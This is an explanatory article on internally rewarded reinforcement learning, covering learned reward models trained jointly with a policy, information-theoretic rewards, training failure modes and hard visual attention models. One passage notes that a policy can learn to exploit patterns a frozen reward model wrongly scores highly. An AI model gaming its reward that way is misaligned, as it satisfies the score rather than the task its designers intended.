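# Internally rewarded reinforcement learning: learned reward models inside the agent and rewards from the environment

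## Where reward is computed in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that walk, and chatbots whose answers people prefer. Usually a designer sets the rule that produces the reward, such as one point for a won game and none for a lost one, and the rule stays the same while the program improves. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave that name to a family of existing methods in which the reward comes from a model that is itself still learning. Understanding why this is unusual requires knowing the standard picture, including its convention about whether reward belongs to the learner or to the world around it.

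### The loop of state, action and reward

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner the "agent" and everything it interacts with the "environment". At each time step $t$, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, $S_t$, and selects an action, $A_t$. One step later, the environment returns a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and a new state, $S_{t+1}$. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory.

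If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. A single function then describes the environment: $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ and receiving reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Sutton and Barto regard the Markov condition as a requirement on the state more than on the process, since the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

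Their example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The rest of the description consists of the probabilities that a search drains the battery. It doesn't include the office's corridors or desks.

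The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and not just on the next step. The return, $G_t$, makes this exact:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the robot finds one can on each of three searches, then runs out of battery and has to be rescued, so its rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −3. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about 0.52, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is 1.375, because the −3 for the rescue is multiplied by only $0.5^3 = 0.125$.

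A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network. The value function of a policy, $v_\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. Value therefore depends on the agent's behaviour, unlike the reward rule. For example, a high battery has a higher value for a robot that recharges in time than for one that searches until its battery runs out, though both receive the same reward of 1 for each can.

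### Learning from the number

One large family of methods adjusts the policy directly. Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a network, and let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return from the start of an episode. A policy-gradient method estimates the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ would raise $J$ fastest, and moves $\theta$ in that direction. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, in a way that depends on the environment. The policy gradient theorem gives an expression for the gradient that contains no derivative of the distribution of states, so the agent can estimate the gradient from its own episodes without knowing how the environment works. The proof assumes that neither $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ nor the reward depends directly on $\theta$.

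The classic example is REINFORCE, which Sutton and Barto credit to Williams. After an episode it changes the parameters, for each action taken, by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta).$$

The gradient term is the direction of parameter change that makes the action just taken more probable in that state. The magnitude of the return $G_t$ scales the update, and its sign determines whether the update follows that direction or the opposite one. The step size $\alpha$ is a small constant.

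Suppose a policy has two actions and one parameter, $\theta$, and selects "search" with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ that probability is 0.5, so if the agent searches, the gradient term is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a return of 2, $\theta$ rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of searching rises to about 0.525. A return of −2 would have lowered the probability to about 0.475. The episode affects the update only through the action taken and the return.

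REINFORCE is correct on average but noisy, and a common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return. Suppose a policy searches half the time and waits half the time, and that searching always returns 12 and waiting always returns 10. Without a baseline, the policy receives a push (the return times the gradient term) of +6 when it searches and −5 when it waits, which averages to +0.5. Subtracting a baseline of 11 makes the push +0.5 in both cases, which removes the noise without changing the average. The usual baseline is a learned estimate of the state's value. Much recent work uses one of two descendants of this method, proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. GRPO, common in training language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by how far its reward is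 above or below the group's average.

All these methods take the reward as given, and the theory does not specify where it comes from. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, counts this as a strength because it lets researchers build the theory into many kinds of system.

### Outside the agent, inside the body

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. This puts the boundary further in than an animal's skin or a robot's casing. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors are usually part of the environment, and so are a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The agent may still understand things it cannot fully control, as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. It can therefore know a good deal about how its rewards come about, even though they are computed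 outside it.

Sutton and Barto always treat the reward computation as external to the agent, even though it presumably takes place within the body, in a nervous system or an onboard computer. They place it there because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will, though not everyone accepts this placement. They allow the boundary between agent and environment to shift with the purpose at hand. In a complicated robot, for example, one agent may make high-level decisions that form part of the state of a second, lower-level agent, and each agent has its own boundary.

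"The agent" therefore means something narrower here than in everyday speech. Barto describes it as the component within an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, and warns against equating it with the whole animal or robot. Its actions can include releasing a hormone or adjusting an internal setting, as well as moving.

Psychologists and neuroscientists distinguish a reward from a reward signal. Barto quotes the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who describes rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more". Food and prizes are rewards in this sense, whereas certain neurons in the brain produce reward signals. In reinforcement learning theory, $R_t$ is a number that corresponds to the reward signal. Sutton and Barto note that a memory, an idea or a hallucination can trigger a reward signal when no rewarding object is present. They also doubt that an animal's brain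 has a single master reward signal, and treat $R_t$ as a summary of the combined effect of many signals. In machine-learning papers, "reward" usually means the number $R_t$.

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, agent and environment, with a "critic" in the environment that scores the agent's behaviour. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) redraws this diagram with the environment divided in two. The external environment is the world beyond the body, which sends sensations inwards and receives actions. The internal environment is inside the body but outside the learner. It contains the critic, turns sensations into states and rewards for the agent, and turns the agent's decisions into actions on the world. A larger box labelled "organism" encloses the internal environment and the agent.

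In this picture, a pat on the head or a word of praise is a stimulus that becomes reward only after the internal environment converts it. The conversion depends on what else is in the internal environment, and Singh and colleagues mention blood-sugar level, memories and accumulated knowledge. In their simulation, the critic also used a learned model. The agent moved about a playroom and received extra reward when a light or sound changed. This extra reward was proportional to the model's error in predicting the change, so it shrank as the model improved.

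Every reward signal in the diagram originates inside the organism, including one triggered by a word of praise. Barto therefore rejects equating the internal environment with intrinsic motivation (doing something for its own sake) and the external one with prizes and wages. Rewards often depend on both environments. Water is rewarding only in combination with thirst, and curiosity, which most people would call intrinsic, usually needs an outside object to provoke it. Barto concludes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. "Internal" describes where the reward is computed, not what the reward is for.

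Li and colleagues reuse the diagram and add a case in which the conversion goes wrong. A child behaves well and the parents praise it, but the child misunderstands the words as criticism. Although the external environment provided praise, the reward that reaches the learner is negative, so the child learns to behave that way less often, just as the return of −2 lowered the probability of searching. This makes sense if reward depends on the child's current, still developing understanding of language, but not if reward is simply whatever the parents provide.

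### Two things called a critic

The critic in this diagram has an unlucky name, because reinforcement learning already uses the word for something else. In an actor–critic method the "actor" is the policy, and the "critic" is a learned estimate of the value function. After each step the method computes

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma \hat{v}(S_{t+1}) - \hat{v}(S_t),$$

the reward just received plus the estimated value of the new state, minus the estimated value of the old one. It then uses $\delta_t$ in place of the full return, so that learning need not wait for the episode to end. In backgammon the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. A strong move in the middle of the game earns no reward at all, but it raises the estimated value of the position, and the policy learns from the rise.

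In a footnote, Barto distinguishes the critic that estimates value, which is part of the agent, from the critic that supplies the reward, which is part of the agent's environment. An actor–critic method keeps adjusting its value estimates to fit the rewards it receives, but the ordinary reinforcement learning loop has no step that checks the rewards themselves. To avoid confusing the two critics, Li and colleagues call the one that supplies the reward a reward model, and most current work uses that term.

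Sutton and Barto report that one hypothesis about dopamine neurons is widely accepted, namely that their bursts of activity signal a prediction error closely resembling $\delta_t$. An older view held that the bursts signal reward itself. Under the accepted hypothesis, the bursts do not occur when an animal receives a reward it fully expected.

### Measuring what an observation tells

Many reward models score a trajectory by how much it reveals about a hidden fact, using measures from information theory. A small example is enough to define these measures. An image shows either a 3 or an 8, with equal probability, and the policy may take one small glimpse of it. The glimpse covers the left edge, which is open in a 3 and closed in an 8. The image is blurred, so the edge looks open for 90 per cent of 3s and 10 per cent of 8s.

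The label $y$ is the hidden fact, here the digit. The *prior* $p(y)$ is the probability of each label before any observation, which is 0.5 for a 3 and 0.5 for an 8. The *posterior* $p(y \mid \tau)$ is the probability of each label given the trajectory $\tau$. If the edge looks open, the posterior is 0.9 for a 3 and 0.1 for an 8.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. It is the probability-weighted average of $-\log p$ over the possible labels, and its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. The prior has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. The posterior has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and by symmetry the entropy is the same if the edge looks closed.

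*Mutual information* is the average drop in entropy that the observation brings, here 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Li and colleagues write it in an equivalent form, as the average of a difference of logarithms:

$$I(y;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y)\right].$$

The glimpse points to the right digit nine times out of ten, and the difference is then $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, about 0.85. When it points to the wrong digit, the difference is $\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, about −2.32. The weighted average is again 0.53.

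The true posterior is unknown in practice, so a trained classifier supplies an estimate $q(y \mid \tau)$ instead. *Cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log q$ for the correct label, measures how good the estimate is, and training a classifier usually means reducing it. Suppose the classifier still gives only 0.6 to the digit that the glimpse makes more likely. Its cross-entropy is then 0.80 bits, compared with 0.47 for a perfect estimate. Replacing $p$ with $q$ in the formula above would therefore put the information from the glimpse at 0.20 bits, when the true value is 0.53.

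Mutual information also depends on the policy. If the policy directs the agent's glimpse to a blank corner of the same image, the posterior stays at 0.5 for each class, and the glimpse provides no information, however good the classifier is.

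## What makes a problem internally rewarded

Li and colleagues define internally rewarded reinforcement learning (IRRL) as reinforcement learning in which the reward model depends on the policy and trains jointly with it. Like the glimpse example, their formal version has a hidden label, a policy that gathers observations and a classifier.

### Label, policy and discriminator

Each episode begins with a random draw of a label $y$ from the prior $p(y)$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ then acts and produces a trajectory $\tau$. The discriminator $q_\phi(y \mid \tau)$, a classifier with its own parameters $\phi$, estimates the probability that label $y$ caused this trajectory. A reward formula converts the probability of the true label into the reward that the policy trains on. The discriminator and the reward formula make up the reward model.

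"Caused" covers two different arrangements. In one of the tasks that Li and colleagues study, the label is the digit in an image, and the policy moves a small window over the image without being given the digit. The image itself links the label to the trajectory. In another task, the label is a skill number from 0 to 127, which the training program picks at random and passes to the policy. The policy has to create the link by learning to behave differently for each number. In both tasks, the training program has the correct label at the end of the episode, so it can train the discriminator with ordinary supervised learning.

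The difference affects what the discriminator should receive as input. The trajectories in the definition include actions, which is harmless with digits because a policy that doesn't know the digit can't reveal it. But a policy that has the skill number could encode it in its actions, for example by pushing left against a wall for skill 1 and down for skill 2. The discriminator would then identify every skill even though the actions had changed nothing in the environment. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, withheld the actions from their discriminator for this reason.

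### One round of training

The image in the earlier example shows a 3 or an 8, and here the policy can look at either the left edge or a blank corner. One round of training might go as follows.

1. The random draw gives a 3. The policy, which so far picks each spot half the time, looks at the left edge, and the edge looks open.
2. The discriminator gives the 3 a probability of 0.55. Its loss is $-\ln 0.55$, about 0.60. A gradient step on $\phi$ reduces the loss for this glimpse and raises the probability to, say, 0.6.
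3. The reward formula turns 0.6 into a reward. With the logarithmic formula, the reward is $\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.5$, about 0.18.
4. A policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE makes a look at the left edge slightly more probable, because the reward was positive.

The next round starts with a slightly different policy and discriminator. Real systems run each round on a batch of many episodes, and the order of the steps varies. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) presents an early skill-discovery algorithm in the order above. The template of Achiam and colleagues updates the policy before the discriminator. Updating the discriminator first gives slightly inflated rewards, because the discriminator has just trained on the correct label for the trajectory it scores.

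The same episode trains the two networks in different ways. The discriminator has the correct label, and the gradient of its loss shows how each parameter should change. The policy receives only a numerical reward, which doesn't indicate where it should have looked instead.

### The accuracy reward and the logarithmic reward

The simplest reward formula pays 1 if the label with the highest probability is the true one, and 0 otherwise:

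$$r_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \arg\max_{y'} q_\phi(y' \mid \tau) = y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Work on visual attention and robotics has widely used a reward based on whether the discriminator predicts the right label. Li and colleagues point out that this reward ignores the discriminator's uncertainty. With two labels, the reward is 1 whether the discriminator gives the right label a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The reward may therefore stay the same even when the policy learns to look in a much better place.

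The logarithmic reward does register the difference:

$$r_{\log} = \log q_\phi(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y).$$

With natural logarithms, the reward is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Suppose there are two labels, each with a prior of 0.5. If the discriminator gives the true label a probability of 0.5, it has learned nothing from the trajectory, and the reward is 0. At 0.9 the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, about 0.59, and at 0.2 it is $\ln(0.2/0.5)$, about −0.92. The reward can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, but it has no lower limit, and at a probability of 0.01 it is about −3.91. When the probability is near zero, small errors in it therefore change the reward a lot, which is the main reason Li and colleagues later replace the logarithm.

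Subtracting $\log p(y)$ makes the reward zero when the trajectory reveals nothing about $y$. If the prior is fixed, this term does not depend on any action, so, like the baseline in REINFORCE, it leaves the average policy update unchanged.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) explains the formula by counting. If there are eight equally likely skills and the final state narrows them down to two that lead to the same place, the discriminator gives each of the two a probability of 1/2. The reward is then $\log(\tfrac{1}{2} \div \tfrac{1}{8}) = \log 4$, the logarithm of the number of groups of skills that an observer could tell apart.

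### Why the logarithmic reward measures information

Averaged over many episodes, the logarithmic reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between label and trajectory. The proof takes a few lines. For any discriminator,

$$\log p(y \mid \tau) = \log q_\phi(y \mid \tau) + \log \frac{p(y \mid \tau)}{q_\phi(y \mid \tau)}.$$

Putting this into the formula for mutual information gives

$$I(y;\tau) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\phi(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y)\right]}_{\text{average logarithmic reward}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \tau)}{q_\phi(y \mid \tau)}\right]}_{\text{gap}}.$$

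The gap is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. For any fixed trajectory, we can average $\log(q/p)$ over the labels, weighting each by its true probability $p$. Because the logarithm curves downwards, this average is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$. The average of $q/p$ is at most the sum of the discriminator's probabilities, which is 1, and $\log 1 = 0$. The average of $\log(p/q)$ is therefore at least 0. So the average reward cannot exceed the mutual information, and the two are equal only when the discriminator outputs the true posterior.

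*The IM Algorithm* (Barber and Agakov, 2003) introduced this bound for sending messages over noisy channels. In general the bound is hard to compute because it contains the entropy of the hidden variable, which is often unknown (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019, *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*). IRRL mostly avoids this difficulty because the designer usually knows the prior over labels. Computing the bound also doesn't require the environment's transition probabilities, because an agent can estimate the average from its own interactions, as *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) pointed out.

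The glimpse at the left edge illustrates the bound. The true posterior for the likelier digit there is 0.9, and the table compares a discriminator that outputs this value with one whose output is too low and one whose output is too high.

| Probability given to the likelier digit | Average log loss (nats) | Average logarithmic reward (nats) | Average accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
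| 0.9 (true posterior) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

The mutual information is 0.37 nats, or the 0.53 bits calculated earlier. The average logarithmic reward is lower than this when the discriminator is too cautious or overconfident, while the accuracy reward is the same in all three rows. In each row the loss and the logarithmic reward sum to $\ln 2$, apart from rounding. With the logarithmic reward and a fixed prior, the objectives of the policy and the discriminator differ only by a constant, although Li and colleagues describe them as different. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, call the arrangement a "cooperative communication game" in which the trajectory is the message.

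Barber and Agakov's algorithm alternates between improving the process that generates the messages and improving the discriminator, holding one fixed while it improves the other. If each step finds the best available answer, the bound can never fall. An IRRL system instead takes small steps based on random samples, so it doesn't have that guarantee.

A policy can also raise a lower bound by seeking out either trajectories that contain more information or trajectories on which the discriminator is already accurate. Suppose one part of an image offers 0.37 nats but the discriminator still outputs 0.5 for every input from there, while another part offers only 0.1 nats but the discriminator already uses all of it. The policy gets a reward of 0.1 for looking at the second part and nothing for looking at the first, so it moves to the second part even though that part contains less information.

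### What the discriminator's loss assumes

To close the gap, the discriminator has to approach the true posterior. The training program knows only which label was behind each trajectory, so it minimises the cross-entropy defined earlier, also called the log loss:

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_\phi(y \mid \tau)\right].$$

Li and colleagues call this a proxy. They say the proper cross-entropy would weight the logarithm by the oracle posterior $p(y \mid \tau)$. In their view, omitting the weight amounts to assuming that this posterior equals 1, meaning that every trajectory contains enough information to determine the label.

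If that were right, the loss would push the discriminator towards certainty even where the evidence is weak. But it doesn't. Consider 100 glimpses in which the left edge looks open. About 90 come from 3s and 10 from 8s. If the discriminator gives the 3 a probability $q$, the average loss is

$$-0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.9/q = 0.1/(1-q)$, so $q = 0.9$, which is the true posterior. With complete certainty ($q = 1$), each of the ten 8s would incur an infinite loss. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 don't require an oracle, because they are the proportions in which the labels occur.

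In general, only the true distribution minimises the expected log loss, which makes the log loss a "strictly proper" score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory of scores for probabilistic forecasts and states a theorem that extends this property to conditional distributions such as $p(y \mid \tau)$. Strouse and colleagues give the same result for skill discovery, where the true posterior minimises the loss and makes the bound exact.

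The remark seems to come from the notation. Li and colleagues write their averages over $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$ and $y \sim p(y)$, as if the label and the trajectory were drawn separately. In training they are drawn as a pair, so the samples are already weighted by $p(y \mid \tau)$. Applying that weight again would move the best $q$ in the example from 0.9 to about 0.99. Separate draws would also make the formula for mutual information give −0.51 nats in the example, although mutual information is never negative. Strouse and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the label first and then a trajectory given the label. Li and colleagues use the standard loss, so the mistake affects only their explanation.

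The loss does favour certainty in one situation, when a large network is trained repeatedly on the same few images. The network can then memorise their labels and assign a probability of 1 to each. This overfitting to a limited sample can happen with any classifier.

### How an untrained pair gets stuck

At the start of training, both networks perform poorly, and each needs the other to improve. Suppose the untrained discriminator reads the left edge the wrong way round. It gives the 8 a probability of 0.8 when the edge looks open, and gives the 3 a probability of 0.8 when the edge looks closed. For the blank corner it gives each digit 0.5. When the policy looks at the edge, the discriminator gives the true digit a probability of 0.2 nine times out of ten, which earns a reward of −0.92. The average reward is −0.78 at the edge and 0 at the corner, so the policy learns to look at the corner.

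Only looks at the edge can correct the discriminator, and the policy now makes few of them. If they stop before the discriminator has improved, both models are stuck. An output of 0.5 is already optimal for a blank corner, so the discriminator has nothing more to learn there. Training doesn't move the policy toward the edge either, because looking there would still lower its reward. A policy that keeps some randomness will eventually recover, since even occasional looks at the edge train the discriminator, but the rarer these looks are, the longer recovery takes.

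A version of this problem can arise in skill discovery even when the discriminator makes no mistakes. Early in training, the policy may behave in much the same way whatever skill number it receives. The discriminator then cannot tell the skills apart, so the reward is close to zero and does not push the policy to vary its behaviour. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022), a paper on robot movement, calls this a "dead loop".

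Gregor and colleagues ran into the difficulty when they moved to neural networks. Their first algorithm worked in small grid worlds with a simple linear model and few skills, but failed with neural networks. They suspected that it failed because the reward was noisy and changed as the agent learned, and because newly reached states tended to earn a low reward before the discriminator had learned to recognise them. They got the algorithm to work by freezing the reward for a while as the policy learned, then freezing the policy while they updated the reward. With a continuous range of skills, only some runs succeeded. Freezing makes training more like Barber and Agakov's alternating steps, and its success suggests that changing both networks at once was part of the problem, though Gregor and colleagues report no measurements that separate the two suspected causes.

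### A reward for the whole trajectory

Li and colleagues formally define the reward as a function of one state and one action, as is usual for a Markov decision process, but the discriminator uses the whole trajectory. Two episodes can end with the same glimpse and deserve different rewards if an earlier glimpse had already revealed the digit in one of them.

The notation still works if the state is enlarged to satisfy the Markov condition. The digit-recognition model already has a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of its 18 glimpses. If the state includes that summary, the whole reward can be assigned to the last step. But no such summary includes the discriminator's parameters $\phi$, so the same last step may earn a different reward later in training.

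Designers can choose how much of the trajectory the discriminator uses. For skill discovery, Li and colleagues use only the last state. Achiam and colleagues compare three methods. In their comparison, Gregor and colleagues' variational intrinsic control uses the final state, which encourages skills of the form "go to this place". "Diversity is all you need" (DIAYN) scores every state separately and adds up the scores. Achiam and colleagues' own method takes 11 evenly spaced observations together, so it can also distinguish ways of moving, such as going round in a circle. The three performed similarly on most measures, but DIAYN learned faster, which Achiam and colleagues attribute to its more frequent rewards. Of the three, only DIAYN's reward fits the state-by-state notation without adjustment.

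### Three conditions and some borderline cases

Li and colleagues do not provide a checklist for deciding what counts as IRRL. Their definition does suggest three conditions, though the breakdown is an analysis of their wording and not something they state:

- *Learned reward.* The reward originates in a model with learned parameters, and the environment does not supply a finished reward for the model to copy.
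- *Policy's data.* The model trains on trajectories that the policy collects.
- *Joint training.* The model and the policy train over the same period, so each changes while the other is learning.

The table applies them to six arrangements that resemble IRRL in some way.

| Arrangement | Learned reward | Policy's data | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | No | Yes | Yes |
| World model's reward predictor | No, it copies the environment's reward | Yes | Yes |
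| Visit-count bonus | No | Yes | No, a counter has nothing to train |
| Program that checks answers | No | No | No |
| Frozen reward model | Yes | No | No |
| Curiosity predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A value function is a learned model trained on the policy's experience, but it only estimates a sum of rewards that come from another source.

A world model's reward predictor is harder to exclude. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, a program that learns to predict the outcomes and rewards of possible actions. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, Dreamer's policy learns purely from sequences that the world model generates, so the rewards it trains on are the outputs of a learned network. The world model itself learns from the agent's past experience. Dreamer fails only the learned-reward condition, and only because that condition excludes learned copies of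 the environment's reward. Each real step gives the program the correct reward to check its prediction against, whereas a discriminator's training data contain the correct label but never the correct posterior. A looser reading of the definition could reasonably include Dreamer as IRRL, and early prediction errors harm its policy in a similar way.

A visit-count bonus gives the agent a larger reward for states it has seldom visited, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit. This reward changes with the policy's behavior, but that alone does not make the problem internally rewarded. When there are too many states to count, researchers replace the counter with a trained network, and the bonus then meets all three conditions.

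Training language models on mathematics often involves a program that uses hand-written rules to extract the final answer from the model's text and compare it with a reference answer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested one such program, Math-Verify, on a benchmark of answers already known to be correct or incorrect. Of the 360 answers it accepted, 345 were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct answers, largely because many of them were in a format its rules did not cover. A fixed rule can thus give inaccurate rewards, but its mistakes stay the same throughout training, whereas a discriminator's mistakes change as it is trained.

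A frozen reward model has learned parameters but no longer updates them. Its training data may include answers from an earlier version of the policy, but nothing the current policy produces can change it. Hong and colleagues warn that a policy can learn to exploit patterns that such a model wrongly scores highly. In their method, Cooper, the reward model keeps learning alongside the policy. At each training step, the policy writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the policy updates on the scores. The rule-based checker then picks out a correct answer, a second language model rewrites it into a wrong one, and the reward model trains to score the correct version higher. This satisfies all three conditions, although only the correct answer in each training pair comes from the policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) instead alternates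 between updating the policy and training the reward model to score the new policy's answers above the old policy's. Training from human feedback may or may not be internally rewarded, depending on whether the reward model keeps learning while the policy trains.

An agent can combine an internal reward with one from the environment. *Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) did this with the reward from its discriminator, which it called a "learned internal reward function" five years before Li and colleagues named the setting. In such a mixture, the conditions apply to the learned part.

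With curiosity, the reward is a predictor's error in predicting the next observation, much as in the playroom simulation of Singh and colleagues. Curiosity meets all three conditions, and Li and colleagues list it among their examples. It still fits badly with the rest of their formalism, because the predictor has no label to recover and usually predicts continuous quantities. They acknowledge that they treat only reward models based on classification. In the abstract on the conference's website, they define IRRL by a reward from a discriminator, which would exclude curiosity, but the full paper uses the broader term "internal reward model".

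Curiosity also reverses the relation between the two networks. A discriminator and its policy both benefit when the discriminator is accurate, but a curious policy gets the most reward where the predictor is wrong, and training the predictor removes those errors. The bound on mutual information does not apply to curiosity. An untrained predictor makes unfamiliar places rewarding, whereas an untrained discriminator tends to make them unrewarding.

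## Learning where to look: visual attention and robot vision

The glimpse examples so far simplify a real research problem. A model with *hard attention* never processes a whole image in full detail. It takes one small glimpse at a time and must choose where to take the next one. This was originally meant to save computation. The computation needed to process a whole image grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while six small glimpses need the same amount for an image of any size. Robots also have a physical reason to look selectively, because a camera can point in only one direction at a time.

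### Why the choice needs reinforcement learning

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the final error. This works for *soft attention*, where the model reads every region and gives each a weight, because a slightly different weight produces a slightly different output. In *hard attention*, the model picks one location and copies the pixels there. Backpropagation can improve how the model interprets those pixels, but it can't directly improve the choice of location, because the error has no derivative with respect to the location and contains no information about the pixels the model skipped.

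Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Computational Time for Visual Attention*, derive what is needed instead. For a single glimpse, let $\pi_\theta(l)$ be the probability of looking at location $l$, and let $\ell_\theta(l)$ be the classifier's loss after looking there. The gradient of the expected loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_l \pi_\theta(l)\,\ell_\theta(l) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_\theta(l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(l) + \nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(l)\right].$$

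The term $\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(l)$ is the ordinary backpropagation gradient for the glimpse taken. The other term is a REINFORCE update with $-\ell_\theta(l)$ as the reward. If $\ell$ is the log loss, that reward is $\log q(y \mid \tau)$, the logarithmic reward without its constant. Minimising the classifier's expected loss therefore gives hard attention an internal reward without adding one separately.

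Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, tried two smooth approximations of the choice of where to look. Spatial transformers sample the image at continuously adjustable coordinates, and Gumbel-Softmax replaces a random pick with a differentiable approximation. Neither did noticeably better than fixed rules such as looking at random places, and reinforcement learning clearly beat both.

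### The recurrent attention model

Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, built the model that most later work starts from, usually called RAM. At each step, four networks work in turn:

1. The *glimpse network* receives a patch of the image and the patch's coordinates, and combines them into one list of numbers. The patch imitates a retina, with a sharp centre and coarser surroundings.
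2. The *core network*, which is recurrent, merges this list with its summary of all earlier glimpses.
3. The *location network* reads the summary and outputs a point in the image. The next glimpse comes from a random position near that point, and the randomness lets the policy try alternatives.
4. After the last glimpse, the *action network* reads the summary and gives a probability to each digit. It is the classifier.

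Training uses a combined loss. The classifier trains on cross-entropy, and the gradient flows back through the core and glimpse networks. The location network trains only with REINFORCE and a learned baseline, using the accuracy reward it receives after the last glimpse. With this reward, the policy no longer minimises exactly the same loss as the classifier, but Li, Yang and colleagues note that the substitution can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

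Mnih and colleagues treat naming the digit as one of the agent's actions and do not describe the reward as internal. The environment rewards a correct answer just as a game awards points. The rule "1 for the right digit" never changes, so on this reading RAM is an ordinary reinforcement learner. Li and colleagues count only the part that chooses locations as the agent. The classifier then belongs to the reward model, and the same sequence of glimpses can earn 0 early in training and 1 later.

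Suppose an untrained classifier labels every image "1". The policy then gets the reward for any path over an image of a 1, even one that crosses only blank corners, and gets no reward for any path over an image of an 8. The reward depends on the image, not on where the policy looked.

RAM also differs from the formal setup, in which the policy and the discriminator have separate parameters, $\theta$ and $\phi$. RAM's location network and classifier share the glimpse and core networks, so training the classifier changes the policy's inputs as well as its reward.

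In the same paper, Mnih and colleagues also trained a version of RAM to catch a falling ball with a paddle in a simple game, viewing the screen through a small retina. The reward was 1 for a catch, with no classifier involved. The best agent caught the ball about 85 per cent of the time and had learned to track it without being told to. The architecture was nearly the same for both tasks, but only the digit task had a learned model between the glimpses and the reward.

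In digit recognition, choosing glimpses helped mainly when the images were cluttered. On 60 × 60 images containing one digit and four fragments of other digits, RAM with eight glimpses misread 5.23 per cent, compared with 7.83 per cent for a small convolutional network that read the whole image. On 100 × 100 images with eight fragments, RAM misread 10.83 per cent and the convolutional network 16.51 per cent. RAM's computation per glimpse did not grow with image size. These results come from small networks on an artificial task and are now of historical interest.

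### Learning when to stop

RAM takes the same number of glimpses of every image, however easy. Li, Yang and colleagues let the policy also choose at each step whether to continue or stop, and called the result DT-RAM, for "dynamic time". The classifier answers when the policy stops. The reward for a correct answer is still 1, but each extra step multiplies it by the discount rate $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a policy whose classifier is right 90 per cent of the time gains from another glimpse only if accuracy would rise to about 92 per cent.

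The discount rate therefore sets the balance between speed and accuracy. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a model trained with $\gamma = 0.98$ took 3.6 glimpses on average and misread 1.46 per cent of the digits. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it took 5.2 glimpses and misread 1.12 per cent.

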